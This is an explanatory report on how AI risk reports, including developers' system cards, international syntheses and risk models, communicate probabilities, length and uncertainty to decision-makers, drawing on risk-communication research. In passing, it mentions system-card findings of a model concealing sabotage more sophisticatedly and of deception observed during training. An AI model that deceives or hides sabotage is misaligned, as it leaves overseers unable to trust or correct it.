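# Communicating quantitative AI risk to decision-makers: report length, numbers, charts and testable claims

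## What AI risk reports contain and what their readers need from them

AI risk reports describe the harms artificial intelligence might cause and indicate how likely or serious those harms are. Governments commission them, AI developers publish them alongside new models, and research groups write them on their own initiative. Different reports may use probabilities, scores from standardised tests of AI ability (benchmarks), expert forecasts or charts of past progress. The people who have to act on them are often ministers, officials, regulators and company board members, few of whom work with AI themselves.

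Risk communication, the study of how to convey information about risks, is much older than AI. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) covers drug package inserts, public health brochures and the summaries that experts write for their less expert superiors. Many AI risk reports are roughly such summaries. By the book's standard, risk communication improves when recipients get the information they need for better-informed decisions, whether or not the message persuades them. Most research on the subject measures something less demanding.

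### The basic terms

A decision-maker is a person who must choose an action based on a report. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), defines the term in much the same way. Decision-makers are not necessarily experts. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that the lay people who understand a risk assessment differently from its authors may include those who must use it to make a decision.

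A risk estimate is the probability that a harm, or a harm of a given size, will occur within a stated period. An analyst can get this probability by counting past events if there is a long record of similar ones. Otherwise, the figure is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how strongly a person or panel expects the event. An uncertainty interval is a range around an estimate, given with the share of cases the range is meant to cover.

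Suppose ten specialists advise a health minister that there is a 10% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will close at least five of the country's hospitals for a day or more before the end of 2027. They are also 90% sure that such an attack would cost between £20 million and £200 million. The minister is the decision-maker. The 10% is a risk estimate and also a subjective probability, because there is no long record of such attacks to count. The range of £20 million to £200 million is an uncertainty interval, and the 90% is an essential part of it. EFSA discourages its scientists from giving a range without a probability, because such a range has no defined meaning.

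Readers can easily misread the 10% as meaning that one of the ten specialists expects the attack and nine do not, an error that Hart and colleagues specifically warn against. The figure also does not show how strong the evidence for it is, since the panel could have arrived at 10% after studying a hundred incidents or after one afternoon's conversation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reports some consensus among risk analysts that a probability should come with a judgement of the knowledge behind it.

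### Five kinds of document

International syntheses review existing research for many governments or institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the best-known one, the second *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, and many of its figures come from other people's studies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a newer synthesis dated November, sorts risks by urgency and potential severity and assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern them. The organisers plan an annual series.

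Developers publish system cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model, what the tests showed and what the model's limitations are. Some companies also publish broader reports on how they manage risk. The test results matter largely because of capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply specified safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) among the cases in which a developer tightened safeguards as a precaution, because a model had set off an early warning or because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

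A quantitative risk model tries to get from what an AI system can do to how much damage will follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, one for each type of cyberattack they considered. Each model has four factors, and in its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

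In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI assistance raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $32 million. The real models are more elaborate. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI use, then asked how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change it. Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between, and simulated experts (language models given the same job) supplied estimates at larger scale. A computer then repeatedly drew values from everyone's ranges and recalculated the damage, which produced a spread of possible totals. In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time of the exercise increased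 the expected damage. Work of this kind is still rare. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes attempts to quantify AI risk as nascent and says many of them go no further than benchmark scores.

Surveys of experts and forecasters collect subjective estimates from a group and usually report the median. Bengio and colleagues draw on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which respondents expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 in the median scenario. This is a forecast of electricity use, not a risk estimate, but a power grid planner could use it to estimate the risk to the grid.

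Trend trackers measure the same quantity repeatedly over time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bengio and colleagues give a 2025 value of about 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. Newer models have since gone well past both figures.

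The five kinds draw on one another. Syntheses quote trackers and surveys, and risk models use benchmark scores as inputs. A minister who finds the same number in three documents may therefore have only one piece of evidence.

### Acting, following and checking

Readers use AI risk reports for different purposes. Some must choose an action now, such as approving a release, funding a programme or doing nothing. Others want to track whether the situation has improved or worsened since last year. Others return later to check whether a report's claims were right, so they can judge how much weight to give the next one. Often the same official does all three at different times.

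A decision-maker needs to know whether the uncertainty could change the choice. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), written to advise the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reproduces a Dutch agency's list of situations where uncertainty deserves extra attention. Among them are results close to a policy threshold and cases where errors in one direction would be far more serious than errors in the other. To follow a trend, a reader needs the same quantity, measured the same way, at several dates. To check a claim, a reader needs it to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and needs a record of how sure the authors were at the time. The Institute of Medicine's committee also notes that recording the type and size of the uncertainty matters when someone revisits or evaluates the decision.

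A report can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible and attaches no probabilities. The scenarios are useful to a minister who wants a policy that would hold up under any of them, and Bengio and colleagues argue that planning for several scenarios is essential given how little anyone can predict. The OECD may well have been right to withhold probabilities it did not believe in, but the scenarios will be nearly useless to anyone checking its judgement in 2030, since almost anything that happens will fit one of the four.

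The same synthesis also covers less ground than its 2025 predecessor, which dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues sensibly narrowed the scope to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, where the evidence is thinnest. But readers who were following AI and privacy have no update to compare with the first edition.

The cyber risk models have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. But the models suit readers who want to track change over time. The link between benchmark score and risk stays fixed, so a new score gives an updated estimate. This works only until AI systems can complete every task in the benchmark, because after that the score stays the same even if the risk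 changes.

A regulator can often find out from a model's system card whether the model has triggered stronger safeguards. Comparing cards from several companies, or from one company over several years, is much harder because developers define their thresholds differently and several revised their frameworks in 2025. Murray and colleagues' more basic objection is that threshold schemes measure ability but not risk, so nobody can use them to work out how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

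Reports sometimes contain the information decision-makers need but put it where they are unlikely to see it. The Institute of Medicine's committee found that the EPA often put its uncertainty analyses in appendices and did not necessarily include the ranges in its summaries. An official with twenty minutes and only the summary table could therefore miss ranges that a later reviewer would be able to find.

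Better editing would fix that last case, but other conflicts would remain. For example, switching to a better test improves this year's answer but means it can't be properly compared with last year's.

### What researchers have tested, and on whom

There is plenty of advice on how to write for decision-makers, but the experiments behind it mostly involved other people. Hart and colleagues reviewed studies on communicating uncertainty and found that students were the largest pool of participants, followed by people recruited in shopping malls, in parks, outside cinemas or through online panels. Only four studies dealt with decision-makers, policy advisers or the organisations that lobby them. The Institute of Medicine's committee had made the same complaint six years earlier, and the one test on senior officials that it describes at length had seven participants, all former EPA decision-makers.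 EFSA ran two studies of its own, focus groups with 39 people and an online survey with over 1,900 responses. These reached officials, but Hart and colleagues warn that both had flaws in design and execution.

There is very little research on AI reports. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* calls the best way of communicating risk an open research question. It also finds that one recent proposal for AI impact cards, short summaries of what an AI system might do to people, covers likelihood and severity but includes little about uncertainty. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), one of the few works about AI reports themselves, describes current impact assessments as full of jargon, suited mainly to experts and liable to alienate the ordinary people AI affects.

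Findings about how students and patients misread information probably apply quite well to a minister reading about AI, at least for simple misreadings. Technical training seems to offer little protection. In one of the chart experiments that Hart and colleagues reviewed, engineers did about as well as a non-technical audience, and the Institute of Medicine's committee cites research in which experts were as susceptible as the public to the framing of a risk. Findings about what people want from a report, or what they do after reading it, carry over less reliably. In EFSA's focus groups, political decision-makers judged statements partly by how citizens would take them, which a patient considering an operation doesn't have to worry about.

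What a study measured also matters. Comprehension is whether readers can correctly report what a message states, such as the chance that damage exceeds a given sum. Trust is whether they believe the source is honest and competent. Preference is which version they like or rate as clearest, and choice is what they decide after reading. Hart and colleagues found that the most common measure was risk perception, which is how large or worrying the risk seems to readers afterwards. They found only one study that explicitly asked participants what the forecast said rather than what they themselves thought of it.

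This is a serious weakness, because risk perception and choice usually have no right answer to score against. In some experiments, adding a graphic made people willing to pay more to reduce a risk. The graphic may have either helped them grasp a danger they had underrated or frightened them. The Institute of Medicine's committee observes that there is no correct level of perceived risk, so nobody can rank formats by it. Trust has a similar problem, because readers may also trust a misleading report.

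Readers' preferences are not a safe guide to what they will understand. Readers tend to like what they know, but in the two main experiments on charts of probability, familiarity with a type of chart did not make people more accurate in reading it. People who misread a chart usually don't realise it and may rate the chart as perfectly clear. EFSA had this problem with a table that used plus and minus signs to show which way each source of uncertainty pushed the result. Some technical and political participants found the table useful alongside a verbal summary, but members of the public thought the signs cancelled each other out. People may also state preferences on others' behalf. Many of the industry representatives and scientists who favoured verbal statements over numbers were choosing what they thought would suit the general public.

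Hart and colleagues found little research on how to convey experts' subjective probabilities so that lay readers understand them correctly. For AI, this is the most awkward gap in the research, because risk estimates for harms that have not yet happened rest mostly on expert belief. Much of the research on risk figures comes from medicine, where a number often represents a count, such as deaths per thousand patients.

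## How the length of a report affects its use

### How long the reports are

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card as a short document giving a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was still publishing documents close to this in June 2024, but its system cards now usually run to around 200 pages.

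The table below shows the growth in page counts. Outside readers reported the first five counts in Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), dave-engineer.pages.dev's *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). The last two come from the page numbers in Anthropic's own documents.

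| Model | Date of card | Pages | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 (assessment and benchmarks) | Workroom Productions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | dave-engineer.pages.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 | *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | over 200 | Workroom Productions |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 244 | *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* |
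| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 194 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 | Anthropic |

The cards have not grown steadily, since the Opus 5 card is 50 pages shorter than the one for Opus 4.8. But they come out so often that their total length matters more than the length of any one card. The five from 2026 in the table add up to more than 1,060 pages. At two minutes a page, an official would need about 35 hours to follow this one company from February to September. Anthropic has released at least two more models since then. James Lyndsay, who uses the cards in a training exercise for software testers at Workroom Productions, tells participants they can't realistically hope to understand one in a few minutes. He asks them to skim a card and pick out one thing that interests them.

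Much of the length is there for specialists. The last three pages of Anthropic's September card are mostly a list of websites that the company blocked when testing the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, presumably so that it couldn't look up the answers. The July card has two such lists, followed by the names of software tests that Anthropic dropped because they gave inconsistent results on its machines. These details help researchers repeat the tests but are of no use to a minister.

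The international syntheses are also long. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, ran to nearly 300 pages with its references. The second, by Bengio and colleagues, runs about 130 pages from introduction to conclusion, and its references start on page 157. The team also published two much shorter updates, in October and November 2025, so readers did not have to wait a year for news.

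### Whether anyone reads them

*Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) found that more than 31% of the World Bank's policy reports had never been downloaded. About 13% had at least 250 downloads, and almost 87% had no citations. The UN's figures look better. Secretary-General António Guterres reported in 2025 that the top 5% of UN reports had over 5,500 downloads each, while one in five had fewer than 1,000, and he added that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it.

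The World Bank figures don't support blaming length for the unread reports. Doemeland and Trevino found that people tended to download the more expensive and complex reports more often, particularly those covering several sectors of an economy, and these were probably not the shortest. Downloads also depend heavily on how many people care about the subject. A low count may not mean that a report failed, since one written for a single finance ministry has served its purpose if the right three people there read it.

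Trials with officials as readers would be better evidence, and health researchers have run a few. Jennifer Petkovic and colleagues (2018) reviewed six studies in which health policymakers and managers received summaries of systematic reviews, which are surveys of all the research on a question. They concluded that the summaries were probably easier to understand than the full reviews, but could not tell whether officials used the evidence more as a result. For *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Penelope Beynon and colleagues sent a short brief on farming and child nutrition to people interested in international development. The brief led readers who had no opinion to form one, but was much less effective at changing existing opinions.

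These results probably apply fairly well to AI, because officials in both fields are busy non-specialists. They suggest that a good summary helps readers understand a report, but whether it affects their decisions is still an open question.

### The Impact Assessment Card experiment

*Impact Assessment Card* describes the closest thing to a test of short AI reports against long ones. Edyta Bogucka and three colleagues, all linked to Nokia Bell Labs, designed a one-page card describing a particular use of AI. It gives the system's purpose, its risk class under the EU AI Act, its benefits, the data it collects and the accuracy of its models. A table lists the risks beside the measures meant to reduce them, and a QR code links to a full report.

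The team recruited 235 people in the US through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Everyone did the same kind of task twice, once with a card and once with a report, each time about a different invented system. One system was a supermarket checkout that identifies customers by their faces, and the other was a camera system that reads number plates in a supermarket car park.

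Participants had to write an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, recommending the system or advising against it. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system, to thank them or ask them to remove it. Two authors then scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Measure | With the report | With the card |
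|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Average score (out of 5) | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| | Arguments per email | 2.61 | 3.53 |
| | Average time | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | Average score (out of 5) | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| | Arguments per email | 2.95 | 3.26 |
| | Average time | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | Average score (out of 5) | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| | Arguments per email | 1.57 | 2.34 |
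| | Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Results were better with the card on every measure in every group. Compliance experts, who presumably read this sort of document at work, finished two and a half minutes sooner with it and wrote much better emails. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of the task, technology and AI had no detectable effect on the scores.

This is good evidence for the card but weak evidence about length, because each "full report" fits on a single page in the paper's appendix. Bogucka and colleagues wrote the reports to mirror the card's content in more descriptive language, so the experiment compared one page of tables and coloured boxes with one page of dense text. Participants complained about the report's jargon and lack of visuals as well as its wordiness, and the results can't show which of these made it less effective. They give a developer no reason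 to expect a similar gain from cutting a 200-page system card to 100 pages of the same prose.

The scoring rules probably favoured the card as well. To earn a 3, an email had to mention at least two risks and two measures tied to them, and a 4 required more than two of each. The card lists risks and measures side by side, so a participant who paraphrased three rows of the table had met most of the requirements for a 4. Compliance experts' average score rose by 1.28 points even though their emails contained only 0.3 more arguments on average.

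Another weakness is that two of the authors did the scoring. They were blind to the document used, gave the same rating 85% of the time, and settled the rest in meetings with the wider team. That is reasonable practice, but someone who had worked on the card might well recognise its phrases in an email. Independent scorers would have removed that doubt.

The experiment can't show whether the advice was good. The systems were hypothetical and the emails had no consequences. The scorers judged how well a writer argued for a decision, and a writer can argue very well for installing a system that should not have been released.

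Participants were less enthusiastic about the card than their scores would suggest. It was the favourite of 58% of developers, 58% of compliance experts and 70% of the public. People who advised against a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who recommended one. One developer found the card a little simple and suspected that something was missing from the big picture. The paper partly agrees, and says that cards can't replace detailed reports where a company has to prove that it complies with the rules.

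Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing length alone by showing non-experts shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. According to *Impact Assessment Card*, readers found the longer versions harder to understand and interpret, but the short version slightly reduced their trust in the AI system itself. A company selling the system would consider that a drawback, but for a regulator it could be an improvement if the system didn't deserve the extra trust.

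Shortening a report saves readers time but doesn't make it useful if it answers the wrong question. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2024) found that documents such as dataset descriptions often gave regulators and civil society groups technical details that did not fit the decisions they had to make.

### Layering, and how a summary can fail

Long reports are usually layered to serve both hurried and expert readers. The headline gives the main finding in a sentence or two. A summary of a few pages follows, then the body with the reasoning, and finally the data, which may include tables, test questions, computer code and references. If the layering works, a reader can stop at any level with an accurate, if less detailed, picture. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can also find the passage in the body that supports it.

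The second report by Bengio and colleagues is, on the whole, well organised for readers who need only part of it. It has one page of key developments since the previous edition, followed by a three-page executive summary. Many paragraphs in the summary open with a bold sentence that makes sense on its own. Each risk then has its own section, with about seven pages on cyberattacks, seven on biological and chemical risks and eight on loss of control. An official responsible for cybersecurity could read the key developments, the summary and the section on cyberattacks, which total about eleven pages, less than a tenth of the main text.

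Even so, a summary can omit a condition attached to a finding. On the page of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can now "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a human about half an hour. This looks like the time horizon at an 80% success rate, not the much longer one at 50%. Using the shorter horizon is defensible and more cautious than leading with the longer one. But a minister who reads only that page might reasonably take "reliably" to mean 99 times out of 100, whereas an agent with an 80% success rate fails one such task in five. Adding "four times out of five" would have taken only half a line.

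Some summaries make sense only to people who have read the previous report. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes much of the model's behaviour by comparison with the company's other models. The model's ability to do AI research is at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, and its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5 and are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, the AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low, and refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August. This saves time for regular readers, but a new board member would have to work back through several documents, two of them around 200 pages long, to learn what the model is being compared with.

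The same summary does put some unwelcome results near the front. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* notes that the Opus 4.8 card's executive summary also flags the training trend Anthropic found most concerning. Placement matters a great deal because few people finish these documents, and few ministers will reach a finding deep in the report unless something at the front directs them to it. In the Opus 4.5 card, the most concerning example of deception Anthropic saw in training takes up pages 75 to 80, according to dave-engineer.pages.dev.

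If a report's own summary is too long or too guarded, someone else will write a shorter one, and that may be the version an official sees. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* reduces the 212-page system card to a short list of bullet points. One gives the model's earnings in a simulated vending-machine business, to the dollar. Another mentions more sophisticated concealment of sabotage, but not how often it happened or under what conditions. Anthropic had no control over which of its qualifications were kept. If it had published a usable half-page summary, the writer could have copied from that.

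### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once had to disown the summary of a major risk report, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team wanted to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was, when too few had happened to work this out from past accidents.

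Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of reactor accidents by breaking them into chains of smaller failures. They estimated the probability of each failure from engineering records and judgement, then combined the results. As an invented example, suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 uses. Multiplying the two gives one such accident in 100,000 reactor-years, provided that the break doesn't itself make the cooling more likely to fail. The study covered a great many such chains and concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The team set out the work in a main report and eleven appendices.

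The executive summary was much easier to quote. It compared the danger from 100 reactors with more familiar dangers, putting a person's chance of being killed by a reactor accident in any year at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. Its charts showed how often accidents would kill at least a given number of people. The line for the 100 reactors was far below the lines for air crashes, fires, explosions and dam failures, and on a companion chart of natural disasters it was close to the line for meteorites.

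The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident, leaving out deaths from cancers that radiation causes decades later. For the worst accident they modelled, the team expected about 3,300 early deaths and about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for some thirty years, or 45,000 cancer deaths in all. Leaving out the cancers made reactors look much safer compared with air crashes, which kill nearly all their victims at once. The team did state that the probabilities for the nuclear line could be off by a factor of five in either direction, but in a note to the chart.

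Critics objected, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978. It approved of the basic method and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. It also said that the executive summary described the report's contents poorly and had lent itself to misuse in arguments about reactor risk.

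In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any explicit or implied endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. The problem was therefore in the study as well as its summary. If the body of a report understates the uncertainty, even a faithful summary will repeat the mistake.

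Some of the most useful findings in Rasmussen's study were that small leaks, disturbances during normal running and human error contributed a great deal to the risk. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and Lewis's group complained that they had not changed their priorities in response. About ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study's executive summary had become known for comparing the risk from reactors with the risk from things like cars and meteorites, but the regulator also needed to know which failures to work on first. Even so, a better summary might not have prevented the accident.

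An AI report can easily have the same problem, with pages of evidence about particular weaknesses summarized in a single verdict such as "low". The verdict also tends to rest on less data than Rasmussen had, since he could draw on years of records for valves and pumps. Before publication, reviewers would do well to review the summary as a separate document, asking where the body supports each sentence and what a reader who stopped there would do.

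### The case for long reports

Lewis's group could criticise the Reactor Safety Study in detail because Rasmussen's team had published so much of it. If the team had released only its conclusions, outsiders could have doubted them but could not have shown where they were weak. This is the main argument for long reports, and it is a strong one when a company is assessing its own product.

Some outside readers want AI system cards to be long for this reason. The blogger thezvi, who reviews the cards at length, calls OpenAI's shorter card "stingy" in *GPT 5.5*, compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. In a later review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepts Anthropic's conclusion about biological weapons but rejects the one about automating AI research. The card's detail helped with the first judgement. For the second, thezvi relied mainly on an outside estimate by METR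 that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability.

Short documents can also leave out what their writers would rather not discuss. Model cards, for example, are short documents that describe AI models. *Impact Assessment Card* cites a study of the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The study found that the cards tended to give details of training but neglect environmental impacts and evaluations.

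A long report can still be hard to check. Lewis's group complained that WASH-1400 was inscrutable and that its calculations were very hard to follow from start to finish. Twenty pages of test questions, settings and raw results may be more useful to a checker than a hundred pages of description. For example, a researcher can use the list of blocked websites in Anthropic's September card to work out whether the model might have found the exam answers online. The list is at the very end of the card, so ministers can skip it.

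## Probabilities in words, numbers and ranges

An official can read a good summary in full and still misjudge the risk, because people disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked his senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) because they think foreign policy analysts still avoid clear probabilities, often on purpose.

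A board member who reads in an AI report that a risk is "low" may take that to mean 10% or 0.001%, and the company may have meant neither.

### Fixed vocabularies

Some organisations address this by publishing a list that gives a percentage range for each phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and intelligence agencies have such lists. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compares three such lists. The table shows the 2015 versions, limited to the four terms the IPCC used most.

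| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | | 95–99% | over 90% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Even chance | | 45–55% | |
| Realistic possibility | | | 25–50% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% |
| Remote | | 1–5% | under 10% |

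The US and UK lists define every phrase they share differently. A 92% chance is "very likely" on the US list and "almost certain" on the UK list. A 22% chance is "unlikely" on the US list but falls in a gap between phrases on the UK list. If an AI report uses "very likely" without saying which list it follows, the phrase could therefore mean 78% or 97%.

A list of probability phrases also helps only if writers use it. The US intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a seven-band list, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments contain none of the listed phrases and use "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead. Strictly, those terms describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability.

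### How readers take the words

Readers don't necessarily follow a list even when they have it. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues gave people in several countries eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing one of the four terms in the table. Participants could consult the IPCC's list while they wrote down the lowest and highest probability the term could mean in each sentence, and their best estimate. When Ho and colleagues reanalysed the answers, only 27% of the British participants' best estimates and 25% of the Australians' fell inside the IPCC's bands.

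Most misunderstandings of probability words occur at the ends of the scale. The IPCC reserves "very likely" for chances above 90%, but ordinary readers start using it at around 65% or 75%. A scientist who uses the phrase to mean near-certainty may leave readers thinking the chance is 75%.

Ho and colleagues tried building the vocabulary from readers' usage instead. In their better method, people rate how well a given percentage could stand in for a phrase, from not at all to absolutely. Averaging the ratings gives a curve for each phrase, and the border between two phrases goes where their curves cross. For example, if readers think 10% matches "very unlikely" well and "unlikely" poorly, and think the reverse of 20%, the border would fall somewhere near 15%. That is where it fell for the American readers whose answers supplied the climate vocabulary.

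When the team tried the new bands on the British and Australian answers, between 40% and 50% of best estimates fell inside them, depending on the sample and method. (The paper's text and table differ by a few points.) That is a clear improvement on about a quarter, but at least half of the estimates still fell outside. Some of the gain is automatic, because wider bands include more answers. The new band for "very likely" is 75–100%, two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's. The new band for "likely" is 40–75%, which may match how people talk but isn't much use to a minister, because an author could correctly call something likely when it has only a 40% chance of happening.

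The method did better with professionals. The team built a second vocabulary from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British analysts' judgements fell inside the new vocabulary's bands, compared with 56% for their own service's list and 53% for the American list. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements were closer to the American list than to the British one.

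Most worryingly for AI risk, the Canadian analysts on average matched "remote chance" to a probability of 23%, slightly higher than their figure for "very unlikely". The US list puts "remote" at 1–5%. The analysts disagreed widely, and in such a small group, a few people who misread the task could have shifted the average a lot. They also rated only multiples of 10%, so the study can't show whether they would distinguish 1% from 5%. Still, an author who calls an AI catastrophe a "remote possibility", meaning 1%, can't count on even trained readers to understand it that way.

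Ho and colleagues recommend putting a number beside a probability phrase, as in "very likely (90–95%)", when the evidence doesn't justify a number alone. This saves readers from looking up the phrase and lets the author give a narrower range than it normally covers. They don't expect any vocabulary to work everywhere, since people may interpret "unlikely" differently for side effects of a common painkiller than for those of an experimental drug. An AI developer would therefore have to test its terms on its own readers.

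### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Many intelligence analysts object to replacing probability words with numbers because they think a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, other than that the analyst feels more strongly.

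Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this claim in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. The officials were studying at two advanced military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. These officials are much more like the readers of AI reports than the students and shoppers in most research on risk communication are.

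In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or military aid to a local force. Half received the probabilities in words and half in numbers. In one version of the rescue, for example, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound in Syria, and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could get them out alive if they were there. Optimistic and pessimistic versions used different odds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

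The researchers had turned the illusion-of-rigour objection into three predictions about readers, and none of them held up.

| Prediction about readers given numbers | Result |
|---|---|
| They support the proposed action more | Support fell by 0.45 points online and by 0.81 among 199 officials at one college. A fall of 0.10 among 208 officials at the other could easily be chance |
| They react more strongly, so good odds look better and bad odds look worse | Online, support fell most in the neutral version (0.75 points) and did not rise in the optimistic one |
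| They are less willing to wait for more information | Support for waiting rose, from 3.14 to 4.11 among the 199 officials |

The evidence against the objection is good, but the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker than it looks, because the clearest effect comes from a single story, the neutral version of the hostage rescue. The 199 officials who showed the large effects saw only that version. Among the other 208, who saw all three situations, support hardly changed overall, although it fell by 0.92 points for the neutral rescue.

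Another possible problem with that explanation is that the numbers may have conveyed a higher risk than the words. Readers who got words were told that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt innocent civilians, while readers who got numbers were told that the chance was 35%. Friedman and colleagues elsewhere cite a review of how people use such terms, in which "unlikely" meant about 16%. Anyone who uses the word that way would have good reason to support the raid less when told 35%. The word version did show where "unlikely" came on a scale of seven phrases, which may have reduced the difference.

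Numbers may also have helped people think. A reader can multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid has only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, but can't do the same with "likely" and "very likely". Together, those phrases probably suggest a better chance than 52%. Friedman and colleagues don't claim to know whether their participants weighed the risks more carefully or just disliked basing decisions on numbers.

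In other settings, numbers can make people less careful. Merrill and colleagues (2019), in *Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity in Livestock Facilities*, used a simulation game in which players chose whether to follow precautions against animal disease. Players complied least when the game showed the infection risk as a number alone, more when it showed the risk in words, and most when it showed the risk as a graphic.

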